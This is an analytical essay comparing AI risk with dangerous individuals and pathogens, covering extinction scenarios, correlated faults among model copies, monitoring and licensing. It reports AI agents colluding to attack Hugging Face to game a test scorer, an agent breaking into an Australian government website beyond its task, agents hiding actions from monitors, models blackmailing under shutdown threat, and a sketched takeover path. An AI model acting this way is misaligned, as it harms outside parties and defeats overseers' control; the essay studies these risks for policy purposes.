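| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat | Vast industrial production that someone would have to hide |

The study is often less reassuring than its sceptical reputation suggests. In passages reproduced in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team couldn't rule out extinction by pathogen and called the heating scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They added that AI's contribution to that scenario was unclear, since people could in principle carry it out themselves. They also noted that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a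 small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

According to the team, an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

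They think the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing. They also think somebody could plausibly build an AI that had all four, perhaps by accident.

An AI could cause millions of deaths as a side effect, merely because people were in its way, but it is hard to see how it would find every last survivor without trying to. The need for an explicit objective therefore seems to apply mainly to extinction rather than to all catastrophes. An AI might adopt the objective of killing everyone for instrumental reasons if it expected survivors to come back and shut it down.

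The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a superintelligence would not be confined to the three routes that humans at RAND thought of. This may be true, but the main advantage of comparing AI with a person was that the comparison required no exotic technology. Anyone who relies on a fourth route that nobody can describe loses that advantage, because they are asking people to believe in unknown inventions. One reader of the group's reply wanted an example of such a route, but the reply doesn't give one.

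### What happens after a release

A person who releases a pathogen can't direct what follows. He can't send the pathogen to islands it missed or respond when doctors find a treatment, and it may kill him too. An AI might keep acting for months or years, observing how people defend themselves and adapting its plan. For extinction, this is the most important difference between the two cases, because isolation protects people well against a disease but much less well against something that is looking for them. Vermeer's team thought an AI would need such follow-up actions to kill everyone, because the first wave would always leave survivors.

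But an AI also needs electricity, computer chips and repairs, and people provide them all. A human attacker can succeed even if he dies, but an AI that killed the people who run its power stations could no longer pursue the survivors. The RAND report says of its pathogen scenario that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. An AI could instead wait until machines could do all this work, but people would then have years to notice what it was planning.

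The Existential Risk Observatory responds that conquerors rarely kill everyone, because they don't need to. For example, the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or one in every 8,000 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the country then surrendered. An AI that took control in this way could keep people alive to maintain it for as long as they were useful, and would then have as much time as it wanted to kill them by any method.

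This shows that counting the deaths needed to kill everyone directly is the wrong way to measure how hard it would be for an AI to take over. But Rotterdam is a poor guide to the right measure, because the Dutch were surrendering to an army that had already invaded and could occupy their cities. An AI would need something to do those soldiers' job, which brings back the problem of hands. A commenter also complained that the reply changes the question, since RAND had asked about killing everyone, not about seizing power. That is true, but RAND's question leaves out what may be the easier path to the same end.

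Richards and colleagues say that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing the environment, and that AI as it stands can do none of these. People supply AI's resources, so it doesn't compete with them for any. It can't hunt anyone unless somebody gives it control of weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people choose to build. For an AI to do without humans, machines would have to run the entire supply chain by themselves, from mining and shipping to chip factories, power stations and internet cables.

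They also argue that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive. Their example is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, which changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out many animals that were more intelligent than plants. The example is awkward for them because it suggests that a species can destroy others without weapons, plans or hatred, simply by growing and changing the conditions the others live in. People fear something close to this from an AI that puts its own needs first.

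The paper concedes that an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs. It proposes teaching people to recognize manipulation and developing software to detect it, as companies already do against email fraud. This seems inadequate, because fraud persists despite such training and a superintelligence would presumably be better at deception than the average fraudster.

Their stronger point is that full automation would take a long time, and each major step would give people a chance to intervene. Nobody could build self-running mines and chip factories overnight or in secret. But an AI might not have to trick anyone into building them, because companies would want them anyway. People would decide whether to automate each step based on cost, so these chances to intervene would help only if somebody also asked each time whether an AI could now manage without humans.

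## One person compared with many copies of one model

Many clever and selfish people have lived, and none has destroyed the world. Some people who doubt the danger from AI conclude that one more such being wouldn't either.

This argument is stronger than an appeal to the historical record alone, because its defenders can explain why individuals fail. Anyone who wanted to overpower humanity would have to plan strategy, persuade people, break into computers, run large organizations and develop new technology, while everyone else tried to stop them. Few people are among the best in the world at even one of these things, and nobody is at all of them. Sceptics expect the same of AI. They point out that the winner of a triathlon would lose to a relay team of a champion swimmer, a champion cyclist and a champion runner. If AI works the same way, an AI that is good at everything will always face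 specialists that are better at each task.

One reply is that general-purpose models tend to improve at everything together, as GPT-4 did over GPT-3. The sceptic can answer that adults are better than children at nearly everything and still specialize. That seems right, and chess programs still beat chatbots at chess. But specialists can succeed as a team. A developer can adapt some copies of a model for one job and some for another, and the sceptic's argument gives no reason to think that such a team would be harmless.

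Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts list of counterarguments, also doubts that intelligence brings as much power as people assume. Americans with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also matter, and an AI may have none of them. Most goals don't call for conquest, either. Grace would like some good romance, and taking over the universe might help if it were free, but it is so difficult and expensive that she never considers it. Clever, selfish people have not taken over the world partly because they never tried. Conquest might be easier and cheaper for an AI than for a person, but someone has to show that it would be worthwhile.

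### Why corporations have not destroyed the world

Anyone who finds a single person too weak a comparison can compare AI with a corporation instead. A large company can do things that no individual can, and its goals differ from everyone else's. Grace rewrites the standard argument for AI risk with corporations in place of AI.

1. Corporations are likely to pursue goals, because doing so is profitable.
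2. It is hard to give a corporation goals that fully match human values. A goal such as maximizing revenue is easy to give, and might serve the company well for a time before it blatantly harmed society.
3. Corporations are more capable than individuals and accumulate power, so they will end up controlling the future, and the future will be bad.

Grace accepts that this describes real problems with corporations, but few people expect corporations to exterminate humanity. She concludes that the original argument proves too much. Its defenders might answer that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, or that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. But then the argument about AI has to include these reasons, along with evidence that AI is different.

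The answer about people seems the strongest of the three. A company that planned something monstrous would need many employees to go along with it, and any of them could refuse, resign or call a journalist. A company whose staff were all copies of an AI might not have this restraint. Grace's objection therefore counts against the view that bad goals and great ability are enough for disaster, but it offers little reassurance about organizations that have replaced their people with AI. She thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she didn't see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely.

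### What counts as one AI

Grace argues that humans owe their power mainly to cooperation. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America who can have drinks from across the ocean delivered. Much of Bob's power comes from other people's intelligence and hardly any from his own, because he lives among people who share and accumulate discoveries and trade with each other.

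For the same reason, she doesn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to achieve what only whole societies have achieved. Even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs. This is reassuring about a single such AI, but much less so about a million machines working together.

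An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. To use the model, a developer loads the weights onto computers and gives the model a task. Each run is an instance, and people usually call it an agent if it can take actions as well as answer questions. All instances of a model have the same weights, but each has its own instructions and its own record of what it has seen and done. After training, running another instance takes only more computing power.

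"One AI" could therefore mean one instance or all of them. At ten times human speed, the low end of Amodei's estimate, a million instances would do as much thinking as ten million people. If the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people three years, the instances could do that much thinking in about 11 days. They would not have a bomb by then, because most of the work was building and running enormous plants. But when a project is limited mainly by thinking, comparing the instances to one extra genius badly understates what they could do.

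Human teams succeed partly because their members know different things and notice each other's mistakes. But members also want different things, so they shirk, quarrel and compete for credit. Copies of one model might avoid those conflicts but lose some of the benefits of variety. Grace guesses that AIs will coordinate better than people and make better use of recorded knowledge. But she adds that a person's power depends on being able to own property, earn money and hold positions of trust, and humans might not let AIs do any of these things.

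### A country instead of a person

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" offers an alternative to comparing AI with one dangerous person. He asks how a national security adviser would assess a country of 50 million geniuses who think ten times as fast as people elsewhere. Amodei thinks a competent official might call it the most serious national security threat in a century, or even ever. He compares the worry that it could take over the world with past fears about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

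Replacing the person in the analogy with a country also changes the historical record we reason from. No individual has killed millions of people alone, but several governments have killed millions within the past hundred years, with help from many people who would never have killed anyone on their own. A country can also be dangerous without being deranged, since it may go to war over land or out of fear. The remedies are different too. Police can arrest a murderer, but other countries have to deter a hostile state, form alliances against it or negotiate with it.

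But Amodei's country isn't much like a real one. Germany had land, farms, factories and an army, while the AI country runs in buildings other people own, on electricity they supply. A real population of 50 million includes dissidents, rival parties and people who just want to be left alone. The copies might all agree with each other, in which case they would be more like one very capable person. Or they might work for different customers on unrelated tasks and never communicate, in which case they would hardly be a group. Amodei says they could work either way. The country analogy shows how much the copies could do together, but gives little reason to think they would act together against us.

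### A million people and a million copies

An invented example shows why it matters whether actors go wrong separately or together. Suppose each of a million people has a one in a million chance of being destructive, and that these chances are independent, as Sotos assumed in his model. On average, one of them will be destructive. By his formula, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none will be, and so about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will.

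Now suppose there are a million copies of one model, and a one in a million chance that training gave the model a fault that makes every copy destructive. The average number of destructive copies is again one, but the actual number is either zero, as it almost certainly will be, or a million.

In practice, a fault may appear only in some circumstances. Suppose instead that the model has a one in 1,000 chance of being faulty, and that each copy of a faulty model has a one in 1,000 chance of encountering a situation that makes it destructive. The average number of destructive copies is still one.

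| | Independent people | Copies, fault always active | Copies, fault sometimes active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of bad actors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of at least ten | 1 in 9 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of at least half a million | Practically none | 1 in a million | Practically none |

A correlated failure occurs when many systems share a fault and go wrong together. If one actor is enough to cause a disaster, as with someone who releases a contagious pathogen, correlation makes the disaster much less likely. In the example, the risk falls from 63 per cent to one in a million. If many actors have to work together, as they probably would to seize power over a country, correlation makes the disaster more likely, because a shared fault can produce a million bad actors at once, while independent people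 almost never produce even ten. In this example, copies become the greater danger once a disaster requires about ten actors.

These numbers may make copies look safer than they are, because they assume a one-in-a-million chance of a fault, and nobody has measured the real chance. We can estimate how often people commit murder by counting murders, but whether a particular model has a hidden fault is a single unknown fact, and its developer might reasonably put the chance at 1 per cent or more. New models also keep appearing, and if a hundred of them each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious fault, the chance that at least one had such a fault would again be 63 per cent.

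The benefit of correlation also mostly disappears when the AI is helping people, because those people still act largely independently of each other. The copies share their safeguards, so a trick that gets past one copy's safeguards will probably work on the others, and many would-be attackers could use it.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It is the best evidence so far of what large numbers of similar agents do when they can communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and from records of their actions and reasoning. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which had been running the agents. Two of them work for METR, an organization that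 tests AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking challenges and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the challenges may have been impossible to solve in the required way. Agents stuck on these challenges looked for ways to cheat, and on July 8 some of them found that they could leave each other messages. Three hours after the first message on what became their main message board, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages there. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on July 11, and by early the next morning the agents had obtained some private database records and private code. By July 13, when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

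The agents were trying to pass a test and had already worked out how to produce correct answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had not found the answer in the required way. Wijk and colleagues think that most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how this scorer worked. The investigators had an AI sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its count, 97 cited the scorer, 89 cited solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 cited helping their peers. The categories overlap, and nobody checked the sorting in detail.

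As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer of this kind, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Instead, hundreds of capable agents spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, because they had drawn the same wrong conclusion from a research paper about the test. Human groups make such mistakes too, but a more varied group might have included someone who doubted the premise. Copies that cooperate well may still all miss the same error. This gives some support to sceptics who expect an AI's plans to contain serious errors.

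These agents were clearly not independent. Of 533 that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. Their similarity probably helped. They often understood cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because similar models working on similar tasks already had much of the context. Communication also mattered, since most joined only after one agent announced a breakthrough and another confirmed it. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its assignment but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". People also follow each other into wrongdoing, but it is rare for hundreds to do so within a few hours.

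The agents also differed from one another. About 95 per cent were instances of an internal research model, and about 5 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Even agents with identical weights had different tasks, roles and amounts of time left. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others recruited volunteers or specialized in one part of the attack. Agents argued over shared files, and one suspected another of sabotaging its work.

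A few agents also had moral objections. One called the attack malicious and decided not to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher because it would manipulate an outsider, and the agent that proposed it complied. But the investigators found no agent that told a human what was happening, and only three to six that considered it. A corporation with this many employees would probably have had at least one whistleblower.

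The 90 per cent figure applies only to agents that were already using the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" allows, the 700 attackers made up 3.5 per cent of them. The others may have had tasks they could solve or never found the board, and we don't know what they would have done in the same position. This resembles the last column of the table, where copies share a tendency that only some circumstances bring out, except that these agents could also lead each other to join the attack.

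In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, describes her surprise at what the agents gave up for one another. Agents risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the group, and several ended their own runs this way, sometimes under pressure from others. She saw no sign that agents tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing. Human organizations need wages, contracts and supervision to get people to cooperate so readily. However, many of the agents that volunteered thought they had already lost their chance of passing, and an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Giving up a test score is also much less than what we usually mean when we say a person made a sacrifice.

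Cotra thinks the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. That group could weaken the company's monitoring and bring in newer models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group might come to control the company, and later seize power over governments that depended on the same systems. One reader of her post offered a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found deception useful.

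The evidence fits the reader's account of the agents' motives better. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, and the investigators found little reasoning about how to deceive people, though they warn that they could have missed some. They found nothing to suggest that the agents sought power for its own sake. But Cotra has a good point about cooperation. To pass a test, these agents pursued a shared plan for days, divided up the work and made sacrifices for it. A seizure of power would require many agents to cooperate in the same ways.

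### Whether good AIs would stop bad ones

Decent people keep dangerous ones in check partly by outnumbering them, and some sceptics expect safe AIs to keep rogue ones in check the same way. They argue that if there were a thousand safe AIs for every rogue one, and all became more capable at the same rate, the rogue AI would never be strong enough to win.

Amodei doubts that a balance of power among many AI systems would reliably keep them in check. People vary enormously, but AI companies use broadly similar methods to train their models and give them values, so those methods may fail in all the models at once. Training is also so expensive that nearly all AI systems might derive from a handful of base models. Even if only a few AIs went wrong, they might use technologies that favour the attacker. He adds that the balance of power among humans doesn't always work either, since some historical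 figures have come close to taking over the world.

Suppose a monitor misses one harmful act in ten. Adding a second, independent monitor would reduce the misses to one in 100, and a third would reduce them to one in 1,000. But if all three were copies with the same blind spot, they would all miss the same one in ten, and adding more copies would not help.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on monitoring of this kind. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had instances of GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, although other instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The instances reading the records made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, and they often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent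 description, and the instance's summary did not make the deception clear. A second instance reviewed the case and suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it. The investigators caught no instance lying but could not rule it out. Still, this flawed monitoring was much better than none, because the investigators could not have done the work in the time they had without AI.

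A monitor from another company should be less likely to share a model's blind spots, but nobody knows how much less likely. When testers threatened models with shutdown, models from several developers resorted to blackmail, which supports Amodei's view. But in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, only two of the seven models acted against outsiders, though there were too few runs to prove that the other five were safer.

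Even good, independent monitors offer limited protection when one successful attack is enough to cause mass death, because they can't recall a pathogen once it has been released. They should be more useful against an attempt to seize power, which takes longer and needs more participants. But a shared fault is also most dangerous in that case, because it could lead the monitors to join the attempt.

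### When one fault is in every copy

Shared weights also give AI developers an advantage that the police don't have. A serious fault in one copy of a model is evidence about every copy, whereas catching one murderer reveals little about anyone else. The developer can then withdraw or retrain all the copies, but no decent government could treat everyone who resembled a criminal that way. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred its own researchers from using it.

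Amodei argues that when one company discloses a fault, other companies can watch for it in their own models. The warning is useful to them because they train their models in similar ways, which is also why their models might fail together.

But a developer can find a fault without fixing it. In late June, agents at OpenAI had already found a way to exchange messages through an internal system. Their heavy use of it caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI investigated, worked on the security weakness it found, and replaced the system, which erased the messages. It approved new experiments on July 7, and by the next day agents had started another message board. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create such boards since at least May, and replacing the system did not remove that tendency.

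The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the cause. The six-day investigation covered neither question. Without the answers, a company can withdraw a faulty model but can't be sure that its successor, trained by similar methods, will be any better.

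A developer can withdraw only the copies it controls. If it has published the weights, or someone has stolen them, other people can keep running the faulty model.

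## What restrains dangerous people and what restrains AI

In the United States, anyone who keeps the 1918 influenza virus without the government's approval commits a crime, even if they never mean to release it. Few people object to this. According to the argument from control, if we don't let private individuals keep pandemic pathogens without permission, we shouldn't let companies build comparably dangerous AI without it.

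1. Private persons may not hold a pathogen that could start a pandemic unless the government permits it, and this rule is right.
2. The rule is right because of the expected harm (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability), and the benefits of holding the pathogen don't change the verdict.
3. The expected harm from a sufficiently powerful AI is comparable.

The conclusion supports licensing rather than a ban. Universities and vaccine makers hold dangerous pathogens with government approval. Anyone who uses the comparison to argue that nobody should build superintelligence must also argue that no developer could meet the conditions of a sensible licence.

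### How strict the rules for pathogens are

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register before holding any of them, and inspectors visit it. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and the law excludes several groups, such as fugitives and people with serious criminal convictions. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also judge whether each person is reliable and keep looking for warning signs.

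The government tightened these personnel rules after the anthrax letters. Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the letters, had worked with anthrax for years with the army's approval. A background check finds people with a bad record, but someone who turns violent in middle age may have a clean one. The rules also don't cover a pathogen that nobody has added to the list.

The main rule between states is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and to stop anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft.

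Governments also worry about people who make a pathogen instead of acquiring one. Scientists synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American policy since then as a series of reactions. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed software that DNA suppliers could use voluntarily to check orders. If an order matches a sequence linked to a pathogen or toxin, a responsible supplier investigates the customer and the purpose before deciding whether to fill the order. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier that screens its orders, asks the government to regulate his industry. He says screening costs money and delays orders, so a rival that skips it may win the sale.

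On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced its 2024 DNA screening framework with a stricter one. Anyone who takes federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. A federal agency will test the screening, and a researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes the policy but points out that it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and that a later administration can rewrite it.

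Congress could close the gap with a bill introduced in January, which would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen both orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules might also spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories.

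In July 2026 the US government stopped funding what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the policy relies less on a list of biological agents than earlier policies did, and can cover any agent if the likely result is harmful enough. But its main penalty is again the loss of federal money.

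American law is therefore strict about who may hold a listed pathogen and much looser about who may make a new one with private funds. Building a new AI model is more like making a new pathogen than holding a listed one, and private companies pay for nearly all of it. If the government copied its newest biological rules for AI, they would barely affect these companies. To cover them, it would have to copy the Select Agent Program, which applies regardless of who pays.

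### Benefits and the size of the risk

The premise about benefits is wrong even for pathogens. Under the July policy, research that might count as dangerous can still get funding if it passes an extra review that includes a risk-benefit analysis. A virus in a private freezer has almost no benefits, so we rarely notice that benefits matter.

An invented example shows when AI's benefits can justify its risks. Suppose a stored virus has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing an epidemic that kills ten million people. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year. Now suppose an AI carries the same risk but speeds up medical research enough to save 5,000 lives a year. If we count only lives, we should want the AI and not the virus. But if the AI's one in 10,000 chance is of killing all eight billion people, the expected harm is 800,000 deaths a year, far more than the 5,000 lives it saves.

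A defender of the argument can also say that the people who would die never agreed to the risk, while much of the profit goes to the company. This is a good reason to require the company to ask for permission, but it doesn't settle whether a licensing body should grant it. That body should also consider the medical benefits.

The claim that the harms are comparable faces a different problem. Scientists know roughly how past pandemics spread and whom they killed. With AI, people disagree about how much harm is possible, and nobody has measured its probability. Amodei therefore wants limited rules for now. He thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be justified, but he first wants better evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail to write rules that would work. He also says that regulation can destroy economic value and often backfires. He heads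 a company that such rules would bind, so he has an interest in keeping them light, but his point about detail is sound, because regulators can write a rule for a virus only when they know which virus it should cover.

A licence for "comparable AI" would need a test for which models count. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a ban on everything more powerful than today's systems and expect the line to be fuzzy. They compare AI bans with the treaties on chemical weapons and the taboo on human cloning, and see three obstacles: people would first have to agree that AI threatens their existence, many developers have strong reasons to continue, and no country can end the race by stopping alone. Timing is another difficulty, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when they already have it.

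Governments have one practical advantage in restraining AI, because large models need special computer chips that are scarce and extremely hard to manufacture. Cappelen and colleagues mention proposals to monitor these chips. Governments could require a licence for anyone who uses more than a certain number of them, much as the Select Agent Program applies to anyone who holds certain microbes. This threshold would be crude, since a model's size is an imperfect guide to its danger, but an inspector could check how many chips someone uses.

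A company that must register, report accidents and admit auditors loses little if the sceptics are right.

A government that wants the power to ban a model altogether needs much better evidence about the risk, because banning a harmless model could lead to deaths.

### The restraints on a person, one by one

Most people would not kill a stranger even if nobody could find out. Developers try to train something like this conscience into AI, with mixed results. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending failed to get the data it wanted and broke into a government website. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared the data to something behind a low fence. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) quotes his complaint that the agent "scaled the fence" although nobody had asked it to. Most human researchers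 would have accepted the refusal, or at least worried about losing their jobs.

Fear of punishment restrains some people whom conscience does not. Bostrom thinks this fear can't protect us from a sufficiently destructive technology, because the people he calls the "apocalyptic residual" would use the technology even if the police were certain to catch them. Fear is an even weaker restraint on an AI, which nobody can imprison. If the AI wants to keep running, the threat of shutdown gives it a reason to behave well, but also to hide what it does. Fines and prison do deter the people who run AI companies, so the law has to target those people.

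A person who needs accomplices also runs the risk that one of them will refuse or call the police. Among the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a few refused to take part, but the investigators found none that told a human. When a person plans the harm, an AI asked to help can refuse. Developers train their models to turn down dangerous requests, and some companies watch for people who keep making them. A plotter may also now confide in an AI system that keeps a record instead of in a friend. This helps only if the model refuses and the plotter has no access to another that would comply.

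Vetting is a check on who a person is and what he has done. An AI has no criminal record or former employers, and a new version may behave differently from the last one. Developers test models instead. Testing can reveal more than an interview, but it has its own problems.

Laboratories also keep pathogens behind locked doors, but microbes multiply, so a thief needs only a sample too small to be missed. A model's weights are even easier to take unnoticed, since copying a file leaves the original in place. But the largest models need a great deal of computing power to run, while a thief can grow microbes with modest equipment. The bigger difference is that researchers can use a virus inside the laboratory, whereas customers pay for AI that can send messages, write software and operate other machines, so a developer that kept it locked away would have little to sell.

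When other restraints fail, the police investigate. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on Ivins. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack took only six days, because the agents had left records. But an investigation can't begin until somebody notices the incident, and with AI, noticing has sometimes taken months.

### Restraints that work only on AI

A developer can test a model in 300,000 situations that tempt it to misbehave and count how often it does, which no employer can do with a job applicant. If the model never misbehaved, then by the rule of three used earlier for years without a catastrophe, we could be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one in 100,000 such situations. Even that might not be enough, because a model that carries out ten million tasks a day and misbehaves in one of every 100,000 will misbehave 100 times a day.

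The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. If it can recognize a test, 300,000 clean results may show only that it behaves well when it thinks someone is checking. People do this too, but an employer sees how they act over many years of ordinary work. Tests of AI can also cause harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the one that broke into the Australian website were all taking tests. Anyone testing a model for dangerous behaviour has to contain it, somewhat as a laboratory has to contain a pathogen it is studying.

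Researchers can also look inside a model, which nobody can do with a murder suspect's mind. They can read every number in the model, change some of them, and see how its behaviour changes. Anthropic's researchers did this when they made a model act as if nobody was evaluating it. But researchers can explain only part of what happens in a large model, so for now inspection can reveal warning signs but can't prove that a model is safe.

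Records are more useful today. Companies can store everything an agent writes and does, but a person or another AI has to read it. OpenAI found the Australian breach only when it reviewed past agent runs, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts in the billions. The records can also have gaps. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

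A developer can stop every copy of a model it controls, as well as correct them all. OpenAI did something close to this in September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The company paused training and internal use of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. It also blocked internet access, and training resumed on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that the exercise had found no easy way to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors.

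The pause shows that a company can stop its most advanced work within days and use the time well. Police could not stop every potential murderer from acting for 11 days while they improved security. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, what to repair and when to resume. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens don't have that freedom. In 2019 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ordered the army laboratory where Ivins had worked to stop its research on listed agents because of safety failures, and the laboratory needed the agency's approval to resume.

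A short pause also costs a company little money, but a company that stopped for a year would probably lose customers and researchers to rivals that carried on, just as Gammack's company can lose orders to suppliers that don't screen. So commercial pressure against pausing is likely to be strongest when the fault is hardest to fix and a pause is most needed. Once other people have copied a model's weights, its developer can't pause the copies.

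### Who answers for what an AI does

The website that OpenAI's agent broke into publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent obtained some data that was not public, but the government says it reached no personal information. The breach did little damage, but ministers were angry about how long it took them to learn of it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
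|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems | 83 |
| September 11 | Government staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
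| September 24 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days, and after finding out it didn't tell the government for another 29. The company attributes that delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email arrived. The government then took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office, and its security agencies had never detected the breach. Australia might still not know about it if OpenAI had not gone looking and reported what it found.

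If a person had broken into the portal, the police would have had a suspect, but here there was no obvious one. The law can't punish the agent. The staff who ran the test had asked for research on medical spending, and nobody has suggested that they wanted a break-in. Crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, which is hard to find when a company's software does something the company did not intend. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

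In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, including on companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The review also suggested a new crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if an AI model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. British law already treats bribery similarly. A company can be guilty when someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

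I think this is the right kind of offence, because prosecutors would not have to prove the machine's intent or a manager's knowledge. The hard part would be deciding what counts as reasonable. The agent in the Medicare case ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. That might be reasonable in a sealed test, but it is much harder to defend when the agent can reach real websites.

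Even a good liability law can't deal with mass death. If an AI killed a million people and a court awarded a million dollars for each, the company would owe a trillion dollars, which hardly any company could pay. A company that knows it can't pay for the worst outcome has too little reason to prevent it. This is the best argument for requiring permission in advance, and it applies to both pathogens and AI.

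### AI law at the end of 2026

The European Union has the strongest law of those compared here. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models against theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating a model, fining the developer, or requiring the developer to withdraw the model from the market. But the duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear how far they apply to an agent that a developer runs only for its own tests, as in the Medicare case.

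California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Its definition of a critical incident mostly covers events that injure or kill someone or reveal a greater risk of catastrophe, so a breach like the one in Australia might not qualify.

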